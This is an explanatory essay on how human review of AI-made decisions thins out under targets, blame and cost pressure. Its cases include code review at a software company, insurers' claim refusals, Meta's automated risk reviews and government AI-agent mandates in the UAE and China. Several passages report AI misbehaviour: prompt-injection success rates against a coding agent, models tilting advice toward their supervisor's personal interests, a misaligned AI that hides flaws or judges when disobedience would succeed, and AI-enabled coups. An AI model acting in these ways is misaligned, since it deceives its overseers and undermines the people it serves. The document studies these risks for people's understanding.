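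Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check produce about 25% more code changes, and it advises governments not to require human approval of every action. That advice may well be right, though it also serves Anthropic's interest in selling the agent. OpenAI's rival coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode. Anthropic published commissioned tests in which hidden malicious instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex and never against its own product. The two companies evidently compete over how safely an agent can run unattended. That competition probably hastened the change of default, but users had already been switching the prompts off for months, more likely out of trust and convenience.

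### A company that doubled its code

A programmer who lets an AI agent run unwatched may still have a colleague read the result. Before new code joins a product, its author usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on, approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review step at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer per month. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

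The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of reviewers grew by half, but the company's total number of pull requests tripled, so the average number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

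| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The change is larger than the shares suggest, because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, people reviewed 89. By April 2026 it produced about 310 in the same length of time, and people reviewed about 210. Reviewers handled more pull requests than before, but the number that got no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 100.

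Three ways of removing human oversight appear at this company within a year. First, it gave each reviewer more to do. Second, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approvals without comment doubled. This looks like a drift towards nominal oversight, although a reviewer may read a sound change carefully and have nothing to say. Third, late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, with no person involved.

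Review seems to have thinned because there was too much code of every kind. He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers approved AI-written changes more readily than other code, as one would expect if growing trust in AI were the cause. They compared AI-written changes with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) similarly suggest that a growing pile of pull requests leads developers to adopt AI review.

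Cost-cutting doesn't explain this case well either. The company set no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. It was short of engineers' attention, and its target counted accepted changes whether or not anyone had read them. The pressure came from a superior's order, so it was hierarchical pressure inside a firm, even if the officer's reasons were commercial.

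The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Engineers undo a change only after someone notices a fault, so the count of undone changes would also miss a flaw that a misaligned AI had deliberately hidden. Still, much of the lost review may have been catching very little.

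The researchers regard this company, which has unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, as closer to an upper bound than an average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software on the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, the same rate as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, which made up 17% of all changes by the end of the study period.

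That gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The people the paper calls "fleet operators" got a human review for fewer than 30% of their changes. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so some of the difference predates the agents. The data also can't show whether a reviewer read the code, and AI help that leaves no trace counts as human work. Even so, human review of code has not collapsed everywhere.

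### Health insurance claims

When a software company skips review and releases faulty software, its customers complain and its engineers fix it, while a health insurer that wrongly refuses a claim leaves the patient with the bill.

In March 2023 ProPublica published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna's software compared each bill with a list of the treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. If the treatment was not on the list for that diagnosis, the software passed the claim to a company doctor, who could refuse claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, as in the worked example, they would have needed 25,000 hours.

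The doctors' oversight at Cigna was almost entirely nominal. State laws generally expect a doctor to judge a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna had a reason to keep the doctors' signatures even if the doctors had no time to read the claims. The company replied that it used the system for cheap, routine procedures, that patients had already been treated by then, and that the software was not AI. Matching a bill against a list doesn't require AI, and the case shows how much an insurer can weaken human review with far older technology. Cost-cutting is the best explanation, because every refusal saved Cigna money whatever other insurers were doing, and the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

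A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns an algorithm called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the algorithm to estimate how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care an older patient would need after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers wanted employees to keep actual stays within 1% of the predicted length. Employees with that target can see a patient's records and disagree with the algorithm, but they have little room to act on that disagreement. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides staff and does not make coverage decisions.

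Patients' families sued in Minnesota the same month. They allege that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People tend to appeal when they expect to win, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often refusals were wrong overall. If so few patients appealed, though, nearly every wrong refusal stood. An appeal also allowed someone who wasn't working under the insurer's targets to review the case.

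The first important rulings depended on what the insurers had promised. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The judge let the claims for breach of contract and of good faith continue because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The next month a federal judge in California allowed part of a similar suit against Cigna to proceed, in part because the plan terms called for a decision by a medical director. Neither judge decided whether the insurer had broken its promise.

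Claims like these give an insurer a reason either to review properly or to promise less. California has limited the second option since January 2025 by requiring a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. But Cigna's doctors were also qualified, and they could sign off on a case in 1.2 seconds.

### Meta's product risk reviews

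Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to assess new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and product teams could not release a feature until the assessors approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a May 2025 report for the broadcaster NPR, described internal documents in which the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects by hand, for example if a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but the product team decides which.

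Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits those no person has assessed. The documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The plan therefore moves some human review from before a decision to after it, when a feature may already have reached billions of people. It also lets a team with an interest in avoiding delay choose whether to call in a person. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises".

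Meta then cut jobs in its risk division in October 2025. In *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, Shibu (2025) reported that the company had told its risk staff that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported more than 100 cuts. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* listed programme managers for product risk and shared services among the affected groups, so some of the lost posts may have been administrative. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* counts over 3,000 people who work mainly on privacy. If that figure covers the same kind of staff, Meta cut about 3% of them.

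Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, described the company's review process in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. In most cases, Protti (2026) writes, AI makes a first pass and experts double-check for accuracy, with manual work as "the fallback — not the default". The system also scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, which might catch risks that a product team would leave out of a questionnaire. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, but Protti does not say what share a person checks before launch or give any error rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the double-checking is effective.

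Saving on salaries looks like a minor motive, since Meta reports spending more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. Avoiding delay probably mattered more. Allyn and Bond describe a years-long push to move faster amid competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap. They also note that the change came soon after Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. If Meta expected fewer penalties for harm, politics may have weakened the case for review while competition made delays more damaging. Meta does not run on thin margins, so competition influenced its managers without forcing their decision.

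Rules seem to have made a difference. An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, requires Meta to review its products for privacy risks. The company still does so, but software has replaced many of the human reviewers. An internal announcement said that decisions and oversight for the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. Meta has the same technology and many of the same competitors in both places, so stricter European law is the most likely explanation for the difference. However, the announcement did not promise that a person would examine each European product.

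According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters, Meta explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60% and having small groups of staff supervise AI agents. It gave up the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology disappointed.

### How common human approval still is

The available data count actions, workflows and people, so no single figure shows how many firms let AI agents act without approval. In the largest count, a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

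These shares probably overstate human involvement. Claude classified the actions, and the researchers' checks found that it sometimes identified a human where there was none. However, a company might also have someone review the agent's output later, where Anthropic couldn't see it, in which case the shares would understate human involvement. Humans were involved in fewer actions for complicated goals (67%) than for simple ones (87%), though harder tasks leave more room for an unexpected choice.

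Approval was rarer in the public collection of programming workflows described earlier, where 36% included it. The two figures are compatible, since people set up scheduled workflows so that they can leave them alone. Among the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, between 39% and 46% had AI draft review comments that they then handled themselves, and between 13% and 23% let AI write such comments autonomously. When reviewing changes, 89% said they checked whether AI comments were valid. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the real share is probably lower.

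How firms review AI work varies a great deal with what they make. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. An architect of driver-assistance systems works to a limit of one failure per hundred million hours. A practitioner at a global software-services firm called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant validation. At a national government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it. The interviewees were hand-picked, so the study can't show how common any of these arrangements is. Bosch and colleagues conclude that trouble comes from a mismatch between the authority a firm gives its AI and its means of checking the results. By that standard, an agent that acts alone on code with thorough automatic tests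 may be safer than one that needs approval from someone with no time to read the code.

Some firms have removed approval of single steps and kept human review of the finished work. According to Anthropic, its customer Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has them return completed pull requests for people to review by morning. Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe, also a customer, works similarly on pricing pages for more than 90 countries. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its automated check returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Reviewing finished work is a sensible use of limited attention, but this review declined at the company He and colleagues studied once the agents were producing three times as much to read.

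## How targets and blame lead officials to stop using their own judgement

The chief technology officer who set engineers a goal of doubling their output did not ask them to review less of it, but they did. Governments also run largely on targets set from above. A director general depends on her minister for her post, and the minister on a ruler or prime minister, so missing a goal that the person above cares about can end a career.

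A state hierarchy can lead officials to stop judging AI decisions for themselves even if nobody in it objects to human oversight. Targets that require AI to do a set share of the work by a set date reward officials for taking people out of the process. Where people remain, disagreeing with the AI is unwise if superiors punish an official far more for overruling a system that was right than for obeying one that was wrong.

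### The UAE's order to move half of government to AI agents

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The UAE counts as an autocracy because it is a federation of seven monarchies whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him saying the agents are for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and agencies partly on "their speed in implementing the new standards".

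Human review slows down the work on which the government assesses officials, so they have a reason to cut it even though nobody ordered them to. Suppose an agency takes ten days to issue a permit, eight of them spent waiting for an official to read and sign the application. Software that eliminates the other two days cuts the total by only 20%. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan) reports that in November 2026 the Cabinet approved a strategy that aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half. To meet that target, the agency must also cut the wait for a signature by at least three days. It could hire more reviewers, but the strategy is also supposed to reduce costs. The cheaper options are to make the reviewers read faster or to let an AI agent approve some permits alone.

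The strategy's other goals, according to Gokulan, are to train 80,000 federal employees in AI, to run at least 90% of agents on secure government systems, and to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%. None concerns human review. The quality goal could discourage careless conversion if an independent body measured it. However, Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* describes rules, approved by the Cabinet in May, under which each agency sets its own targets and indicators through a team led by its minister or head. The people the ruler is assessing therefore have a large say in how their success is measured.

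Targets can also grow as they pass down the hierarchy. In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs presented a plan to convert 75% of its own operations and services, and the Presidential Court received orders to convert the same share, according to Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026). Each also created an award for its three best AI agents. The heads of these two offices run the national project, so other ministers may well conclude that 50% is the minimum acceptable.

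A higher share of converted services matters because it includes harder decisions. An agency might have 100 services, of which 40 need almost no judgement, such as sending out a copy of a certificate, 30 need some, and 30 need a great deal, such as deciding whether a family may stay in the country. A sensible director would convert the easiest first. At 50% she would have converted the 40 easiest and ten that need some judgement, and at 75% she would have converted all 70 of the easier services and five of the hardest.

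### What the UAE has converted and who still checks

The Cabinet chose the first services in May 2026 but publicly named only four broad categories: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Two days later the government launched its first four agents, which support procurement teams, help verify data in tax audits, find information for customer service staff, and manage IT services (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*). Most of them help employees who still do the job. That role falls well short of the agents "making decisions independently" that officials had presented to the prime minister earlier that month (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, 2026).

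In June, The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE replaces manual work permit reviews with AI-powered assessment system* described software that would screen work permit applicants on their qualifications, experience and technical knowledge. The magazine does not report whether an official still signs each refusal, so its headline is weak evidence that human review has gone.

The government has described several remaining checks in a guide to designing services with agents, which the committee running the project issued in August. According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *Agentic AI Committee Launches Unified Guide to Designing Government Services* (2026), the assistant must get the user's consent before taking any action and pass the case to a specialist employee when necessary. Users can ask questions, correct mistakes and object to the result. Consent protects an applicant from unwanted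 actions, such as a payment or a form sent in her name, but does little to protect her from a wrong refusal. She can object only after she receives the refusal, and the report doesn't mention an official who must read it first.

The federal government oversees the agents through what Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, calls a control tower. Khalil (2026) reports in *Omar Al Olama* that it records the agents' actions and how they reach decisions, so that AI systems and employees can audit them continuously. This places human oversight on or over the loop. Its value depends on how many of the recorded decisions a person reviews and whether that person can stop an agent, but the minister gave no figures for either.

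Officials have also adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" for a strand of the project that brings agents into policy-making, planning and the assessment of government performance. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) suggests that this work may test the principle. The Week magazine's *Human-centric AI* (2026) says officials keep judgement over "consequential matters", but it cites no rule defining which matters those are. In the same month as the plan, a policy brief from Dubai's school of government, MBRSG's *Human-in-the-Loop for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that people are becoming less able to manage or interfere with the decisions of AI systems.

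By late November the government had put 50 federal agencies through 90-day sprints to develop agents, opened a laboratory for testing services with their users, and signed up 17 companies and institutions as partners for FedAI, a shared platform for running agents. It had also given agencies another order with a deadline. Al Bayan's *Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) reports that every federal agency must connect its services to Mira, a personal assistant due in March 2027, on a timetable that the Cabinet approves.

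By then, seven of the 24 months had passed, and the government had not announced what share of services it had converted. The deadline may also be moving from April to October 2028. Khalil reports that Al Olama spoke in October of reaching half of services over the next two years, though he may just have been repeating the original phrase. The plan shows a ruler pressing for speed by tying careers to it, but nobody outside the government can yet tell how much human review has disappeared as a result.

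### What China's "AI Plus" goals measure

China has set larger percentages for a different measure, the penetration of new smart devices and AI agents. The central government's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), which lays out its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy and society, sets targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Smart devices include phones, computers and cars with AI built in, so a farmer who buys a phone with an AI assistant presumably adds to the figure even if no official changes how they make decisions.

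The percentages therefore measure how widely people and organisations use AI products. They are not a goal for unsupervised decisions, since a country could reach 90% with a person approving every official act. The State Council set no number for government itself, but it wants AI's role in public governance to be "significantly enhanced" by 2027.

The plan can still pressure officials, because the State Council addressed it to every provincial government and ministry. A provincial leader can't make people buy phones, but he can order his own departments to use AI, which is the easiest way to show Beijing that he is following the plan.

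Local officials had shown the same eagerness months before they had a percentage target. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download and run, and Premier Li Qiang invited the company's founder to a meeting with leading experts. Within weeks, dozens of city and district governments announced that they had installed DeepSeek's models in their systems, apparently needing only this sign of approval from the top. These announcements don't show that staff use the models or trust the models' answers more than their own.

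### Why an official obeys alerts that are usually wrong

Officials can also stop using their own judgement when they have no target to meet. Suppose an AI system sends a police officer alerts about people it classifies as likely offenders. He can obey an alert and bring the person in, or override it and close the case. If he overrides a correct alert, an offender goes free and his superior finds his name on the decision. The harm to him, in lost pay, promotion and reputation, is 100. If he obeys a false alert, an innocent person spends a day at the station and he loses an afternoon, a harm to him of 1. These numbers are invented, as is the assumption that alerts are right 10% of the time.

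| Cost to the officer | Alert is right (10%) | Alert is false (90%) | Average per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| He obeys | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| He overrides | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose an official is penalised 100 times as heavily for overriding a correct alert as for obeying a false one. When nine alerts in ten are false, his expected penalty is still about eleven times as high if he overrides, so he obeys, although he knows how often the alerts are wrong. If *p* is the share of alerts that are correct, obeying carries the lower expected penalty as long as 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 1/101. He therefore keeps obeying until fewer than about 1% of alerts are correct.

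An accuracy of 10% is normal when a system looks for something rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 is an offender, and the system flags 90% of offenders and 0.8% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 800, so roughly one alert in ten is right.

The officer also has little reason to read the file. It can change his decision only if it lowers the chance that the alert is right from 10% to below 1%. To do that, it must contain evidence more than eleven times as likely to turn up for an innocent person as for an offender. An ordinary sign of innocence, such as a plausible explanation for a journey, won't be enough. Even if reading the file always revealed the truth, it would save him only the 0.9 he now loses by obeying. If he counts the effort of reading as a loss of 2, he skips it.

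A careful reading of each alert is worth much more to other people than to the officer. Suppose nine in ten alerts are false, obeying a false alert does 20 units of harm to an innocent person, and letting an offender go free does 100 units of harm to the public. Leaving aside the officer's own losses, obeying every alert does an average of 18 units of harm per alert, and overriding every alert does 10. A perfect reading would prevent both harms, so it is worth at least 10 units to other people but at most 0.9 to the officer, who is the only person who can do it. He stays in his post and signs every alert, so his oversight is only nominal, even though nobody told him to stop using his judgement.

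The ratio between the two penalties matters more than their size. If the penalty for overriding a correct alert were 10 instead of 100, the officer's average penalty would be 1.0 for overriding and 0.9 for obeying. Nearly any sign of innocence would then make overriding the better choice for him, so he would have some reason to look for one. With alerts right 10% of the time, a superior who wanted him to override by default would have to cut the penalty for a wrong override from 100 to below 9, or raise the penalty for obeying a false alert from 1 to above about 11.

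In real hierarchies, officials can be easier to blame for wrongly overriding an AI system than for wrongly following it. An overridden alert leaves a record that a superior can find when something goes wrong, but if police question an innocent person and release them, there may be no record that anyone counts as a mistake. Better logs could make this worse. If a system like the UAE's control tower also recorded every employee who overruled an agent, superiors would know whom to blame for a bad override but would still have to investigate to find a wrongful approval.

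Chinese officials have long worked under "one-vote veto" rules, under which a single serious failure, such as a large protest, can cancel out an official's other achievements for the year. Police acting on alerts from Xinjiang's surveillance platform probably face similar incentives. The party leadership has recognised that fear of punishment makes officials passive, and in 2018 it called for more tolerance of honest mistakes by officials who show initiative. It is unclear whether anyone has applied that policy to an official who overruled an AI system.

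Blame can also be unequal in democracies and private companies. A social worker in a democracy who dismisses a correct warning about a child may end up on the front page, while a family she investigates needlessly seldom does. At the company naviHealth, managers reportedly held employees to an algorithm's predictions, and employees could get into trouble for disagreeing with it. Autocracy probably makes the penalty for wrongly acting on a warning even smaller, because people whom officials have wronged find it harder to sue, campaign or interest a newspaper.

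Nobody appears to have measured these burdens for real officials, so the example shows how the mechanism could work, not how common it is. It also leaves out conscience. Some officers will read the file because they don't want to detain an innocent person, and the calculation only shows how much they sacrifice by reading it.

### Whether orders to keep a person in charge work

A ruler can also order restraint, and a hierarchy can pass that order to every agency at once. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main planning agency, require government departments to keep large AI models in a "supportive" role. In most of the thirteen suggested uses, software drafts, searches, predicts or recommends while officials decide. Departments must also review what models produce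 for the public, label it as AI output, keep logs and audit them regularly.

The regulator also tells departments to avoid "blind pursuit of technological leadership" and "forced or ineffective usage". It says county governments should, in principle, use models from the level above them instead of building their own, which would limit local rushes like the one that followed DeepSeek's release.

An official who wants to impress his superiors is more likely to follow these rules when those superiors can easily check. A province can count the models its counties run, but it can't easily tell whether a clerk thought about a recommendation before accepting it, so the "supportive" role is much harder to enforce. The police officer's system in the example is also supportive, since it only makes recommendations, but he accepts every one.

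Some departments could also meet the demand for content review without a human reviewer, because they may choose among measures that include manual review, automatic filtering and having several models check each other. The strictest wording covers services to the public, such as answering questions and helping with forms. For law enforcement, where a mistake could do more harm, the regulator relies mainly on the general rule that AI should assist. It names no penalty for departments that let officials approve everything, and it encourages departments to explore AI agents. It calls the document a "basic reference", which gives the document less force than a law.

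In February 2025 Futian, a district of the southern city of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's models to handle tasks such as checking documents and sorting requests from residents. The district's interim rules assign each system a human supervisor, or guardian, who is accountable for what it does.

In the blame calculation, having a guardian increases the penalty for obeying a system that is wrong. If the guardian's penalty for each wrong result is above about 11, she has a reason to override the system, and to read the file first. The rule works only if someone discovers the mistake and the guardian had enough time to prevent it. The district reported that its AI employees cut document review time by 90%. A guardian who used to spend ten minutes on a document and now has one may catch spelling mistakes but probably won't catch a badly reasoned decision. She would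 then have the responsibility without power that Gaube and colleagues warn against.

Neither China nor the UAE appears to have published how often officials reject what their AI systems propose, so there is no direct test of whether the rules work. The closest evidence is from the software company, where human review declined even though the target left reviewers free to reject any change. If officials respond in the same way, they will put meeting a numerical target by a deadline, when their careers depend on it, ahead of a general instruction to keep people in charge. Futian's rule has a better chance of working than a general instruction because a named person has something to lose.

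### When officials only pretend to adopt AI

Officials under pressure to meet a target can also falsify the results. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a province in north-east China, admitted that local governments there had inflated their fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014. This happens in democracies too. Ambulances in England were supposed to reach most top-priority calls within eight minutes, and some services altered the recorded times, according to a 2006 article on health service targets by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood.

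Chinese regulators evidently expect something similar with AI. The party had already issued rules against "formalism at the fingertips", its name for government apps and chat groups that burden junior officials with compulsory check-ins and rankings. The 2025 guidelines also warn against "digital formalism". Regulators have probably seen the problem already, but the warning doesn't show how often officials install a model to please their superiors and then ignore it.

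The UAE's public announcements don't define when a service counts as converted. A ministry could rename an existing chatbot as an agent, or count a service in which AI fills in one form. Usage figures can also be unclear. ADNOC, the UAE's state oil company, reported that use of AI agents had reached 80% over 90 days, but readers can't tell from that figure whether employees rely on the agents or open them once a week because their managers track usage.

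Faked adoption may protect human oversight, since officials who only pretend to use an agent still make the decisions themselves. But the protection can be short-lived. If a ministry reports that agents now run half of its services, the finance ministry may believe it and cut a third of the reviewers. The remaining staff then have to do the same work with fewer people, which gives them good reason to actually let the AI decide.

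Faking is also harder when superiors can see the activity directly. The software company logged every accepted change centrally, and its developers met their target without inflating the count. FedAI and the control tower could give the UAE's leaders a similar view of which agencies really use agents. That would make false reports riskier and push agencies towards the real conversions that put human review under pressure.

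Officials can also fake oversight. A department that must prove it reviews AI output can produce signatures, logs and standard reasons for approval, and Chinese leaders already complain that officials spend their time creating records to prove they have worked. A superior who controls the system could easily plant false alerts to check whether the reviews are real, a test that outsiders can rarely run, but he would do so only if he wanted to know.

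## Why rulers would replace their officials with AI, and why they would keep them

Officials who fake their use of AI, or sign decisions they have not read, give a ruler a reason to replace them. No ruler has yet handed most of a state's work to software, so the arguments for and against it draw on theory, history and how current AI systems behave. These arguments apply most strongly to autocrats, who have good reason to fear their own generals and ministers. An elected leader may also want more obedient staff, but has to get the change past a legislature and the courts.

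### Subordinates who can refuse

A dictator's soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, his clerks can leak a document or mislay it, and a general with a few battalions can overthrow him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could free a leader from this dependence. Their argument comes down to three premises:

1. A ruler's orders take effect only if many people carry them out, and those people can refuse, leak or join a coup.
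2. Advanced AI could do their work, with drones and robots in place of soldiers and police.
3. Developers could make that AI obey one person, whereas a ruler has to earn people's loyalty and keep it.

If all three hold, a ruler who replaces his subordinates no longer needs anyone's consent.

The second premise is the furthest from being true. Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Software does far more office work now than when the report came out, but states still rely on people to make arrests and break up protests. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not enforce anything, so rulers still need henchmen, who can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran is the clearest recent case. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the government had installed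 AI street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but the cameras could not prevent millions of people from protesting in January 2026. To survive, the regime needed gunmen who would obey. It used live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

The third premise depends on who sets the AI's instructions. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to obedience, and nobody has settled what an AI should do when an order and the law conflict. In a war or other emergency, people may also check less carefully whose orders a system puts first. O'Keefe et al. (2025) contrast loyal "AI henchmen" with AI designed to follow the law. Law-following AI would restrain a president in a country with independent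 courts, but it would do much less to restrain an autocrat, who can change the law or choose the judges who interpret it.

Some AI models might refuse an autocrat's requests, and *The Dictatorship Eval* proposes a way to test how they respond to authoritarian ones. A commercial model's refusal would inconvenience a government but probably not stop it, since the government can download an open model and retrain it.

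### Loyal subordinates or able ones

Rulers already protect themselves from disloyal subordinates by appointing mediocre ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that an able minister is better at judging which plots will succeed, and so knows when betrayal is safe. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence.

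Suppose a state yields its ruler 100 under an able chief minister and 70 under a mediocre one. A rival who cannot win without the minister's help offers him a reward worth 30 to help overthrow the ruler. With that help, the rival is strong enough to win in 20% of cases. In the rest, the plot fails and the minister is executed, a loss he values at 50. If he stays loyal, he keeps a salary worth 10.

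The able minister can tell strong rivals from weak ones, so he joins the strong ones. The mediocre minister can't tell, and joining would leave him 34 worse off on average, so he stays loyal. With the able minister, the ruler survives 80% of the time and has an expected payoff of 80, compared with 70 with the mediocre one. But if rivals are strong in 40% of cases, the expected payoff with the able minister falls to 60, and the ruler does better with the mediocre one. Egorov and Sonin likewise find that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most willing to give up competence. Sonin later called the work a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), useful for a rough idea but not for precise forecasts.

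An AI that was as able as the better minister and certain never to betray the ruler would be worth 100 to either ruler, a gain of 30 for the insecure one and 20 for the more secure one. If rivals were strong in only 5% of cases, the gain would be 5. The rulers who would gain most from replacing their officials are therefore those whose officials are most able to stop them.

The argument also holds only if the AI is loyal to the ruler and not to whoever uses it every day. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading AI models as advisers inside organisations and found that they tilted their recommendations towards the personal interests of the supervisor they reported to. They did this without being instructed to, and even when told to be objective. The tilt was stronger when they reported to a chief executive than when they reported to the board or an outside auditor. If models behave the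 same way in government, an AI that works for the interior minister will favour the interior minister, and the ruler will still have the problem of disloyal subordinates. The experiments covered advice in a corporate setting, so they are only suggestive about how an AI would act in a ministry.

A ruler who replaced a minister with a misaligned AI would still face the full problem Egorov and Sonin describe. In their model, ability is dangerous only because the minister has interests of his own, and a misaligned AI would too. The more capable it was, the better it could judge when disobedience would succeed.

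A ruler may prefer to keep his officials and use AI to watch them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes monitoring and replacement as two ways out of the trade-off, but doubts that either will work as well as rulers hope. An AI system can detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. China tried this with Zero Trust, a system that searched government databases for signs of corruption. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that it had caught 8,721 officials in some 30 counties and cities, and that several local governments had already switched it off. This suggests that officials have some power to resist monitoring.

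Monitoring officials can weaken human oversight even if none of them loses their job. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, the political scientist Maria Nagawa describes officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate as a quiet protection for democracy, and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out. A watched official can still read a file and see that the AI is wrong, but she is less likely to delay the order until someone reconsiders it.

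### Knowledge that never reached the capital

Rulers have also needed local officials because those officials know things that nobody in the capital does. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made the same point against central planning, arguing that much useful knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words, so the people who have it should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI undermines Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting the centre process far more of it.

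Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers. Headquarters can handle the affairs of only *K* of them. When it coordinates a manager's work with the others', her extra effort becomes λ times as valuable. Without headquarters she could achieve a share α of that effort's uncoordinated value. Once local knowledge can travel, central control is sure to be more efficient if

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

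A ruler might have 100 districts whose governors could achieve a fifth of the value alone. If the capital can handle only 20 districts, coordination must make effort about six times as valuable before central control is sure to win. If AI lets the capital handle all 100, coordination only has to make effort about 20% more valuable.

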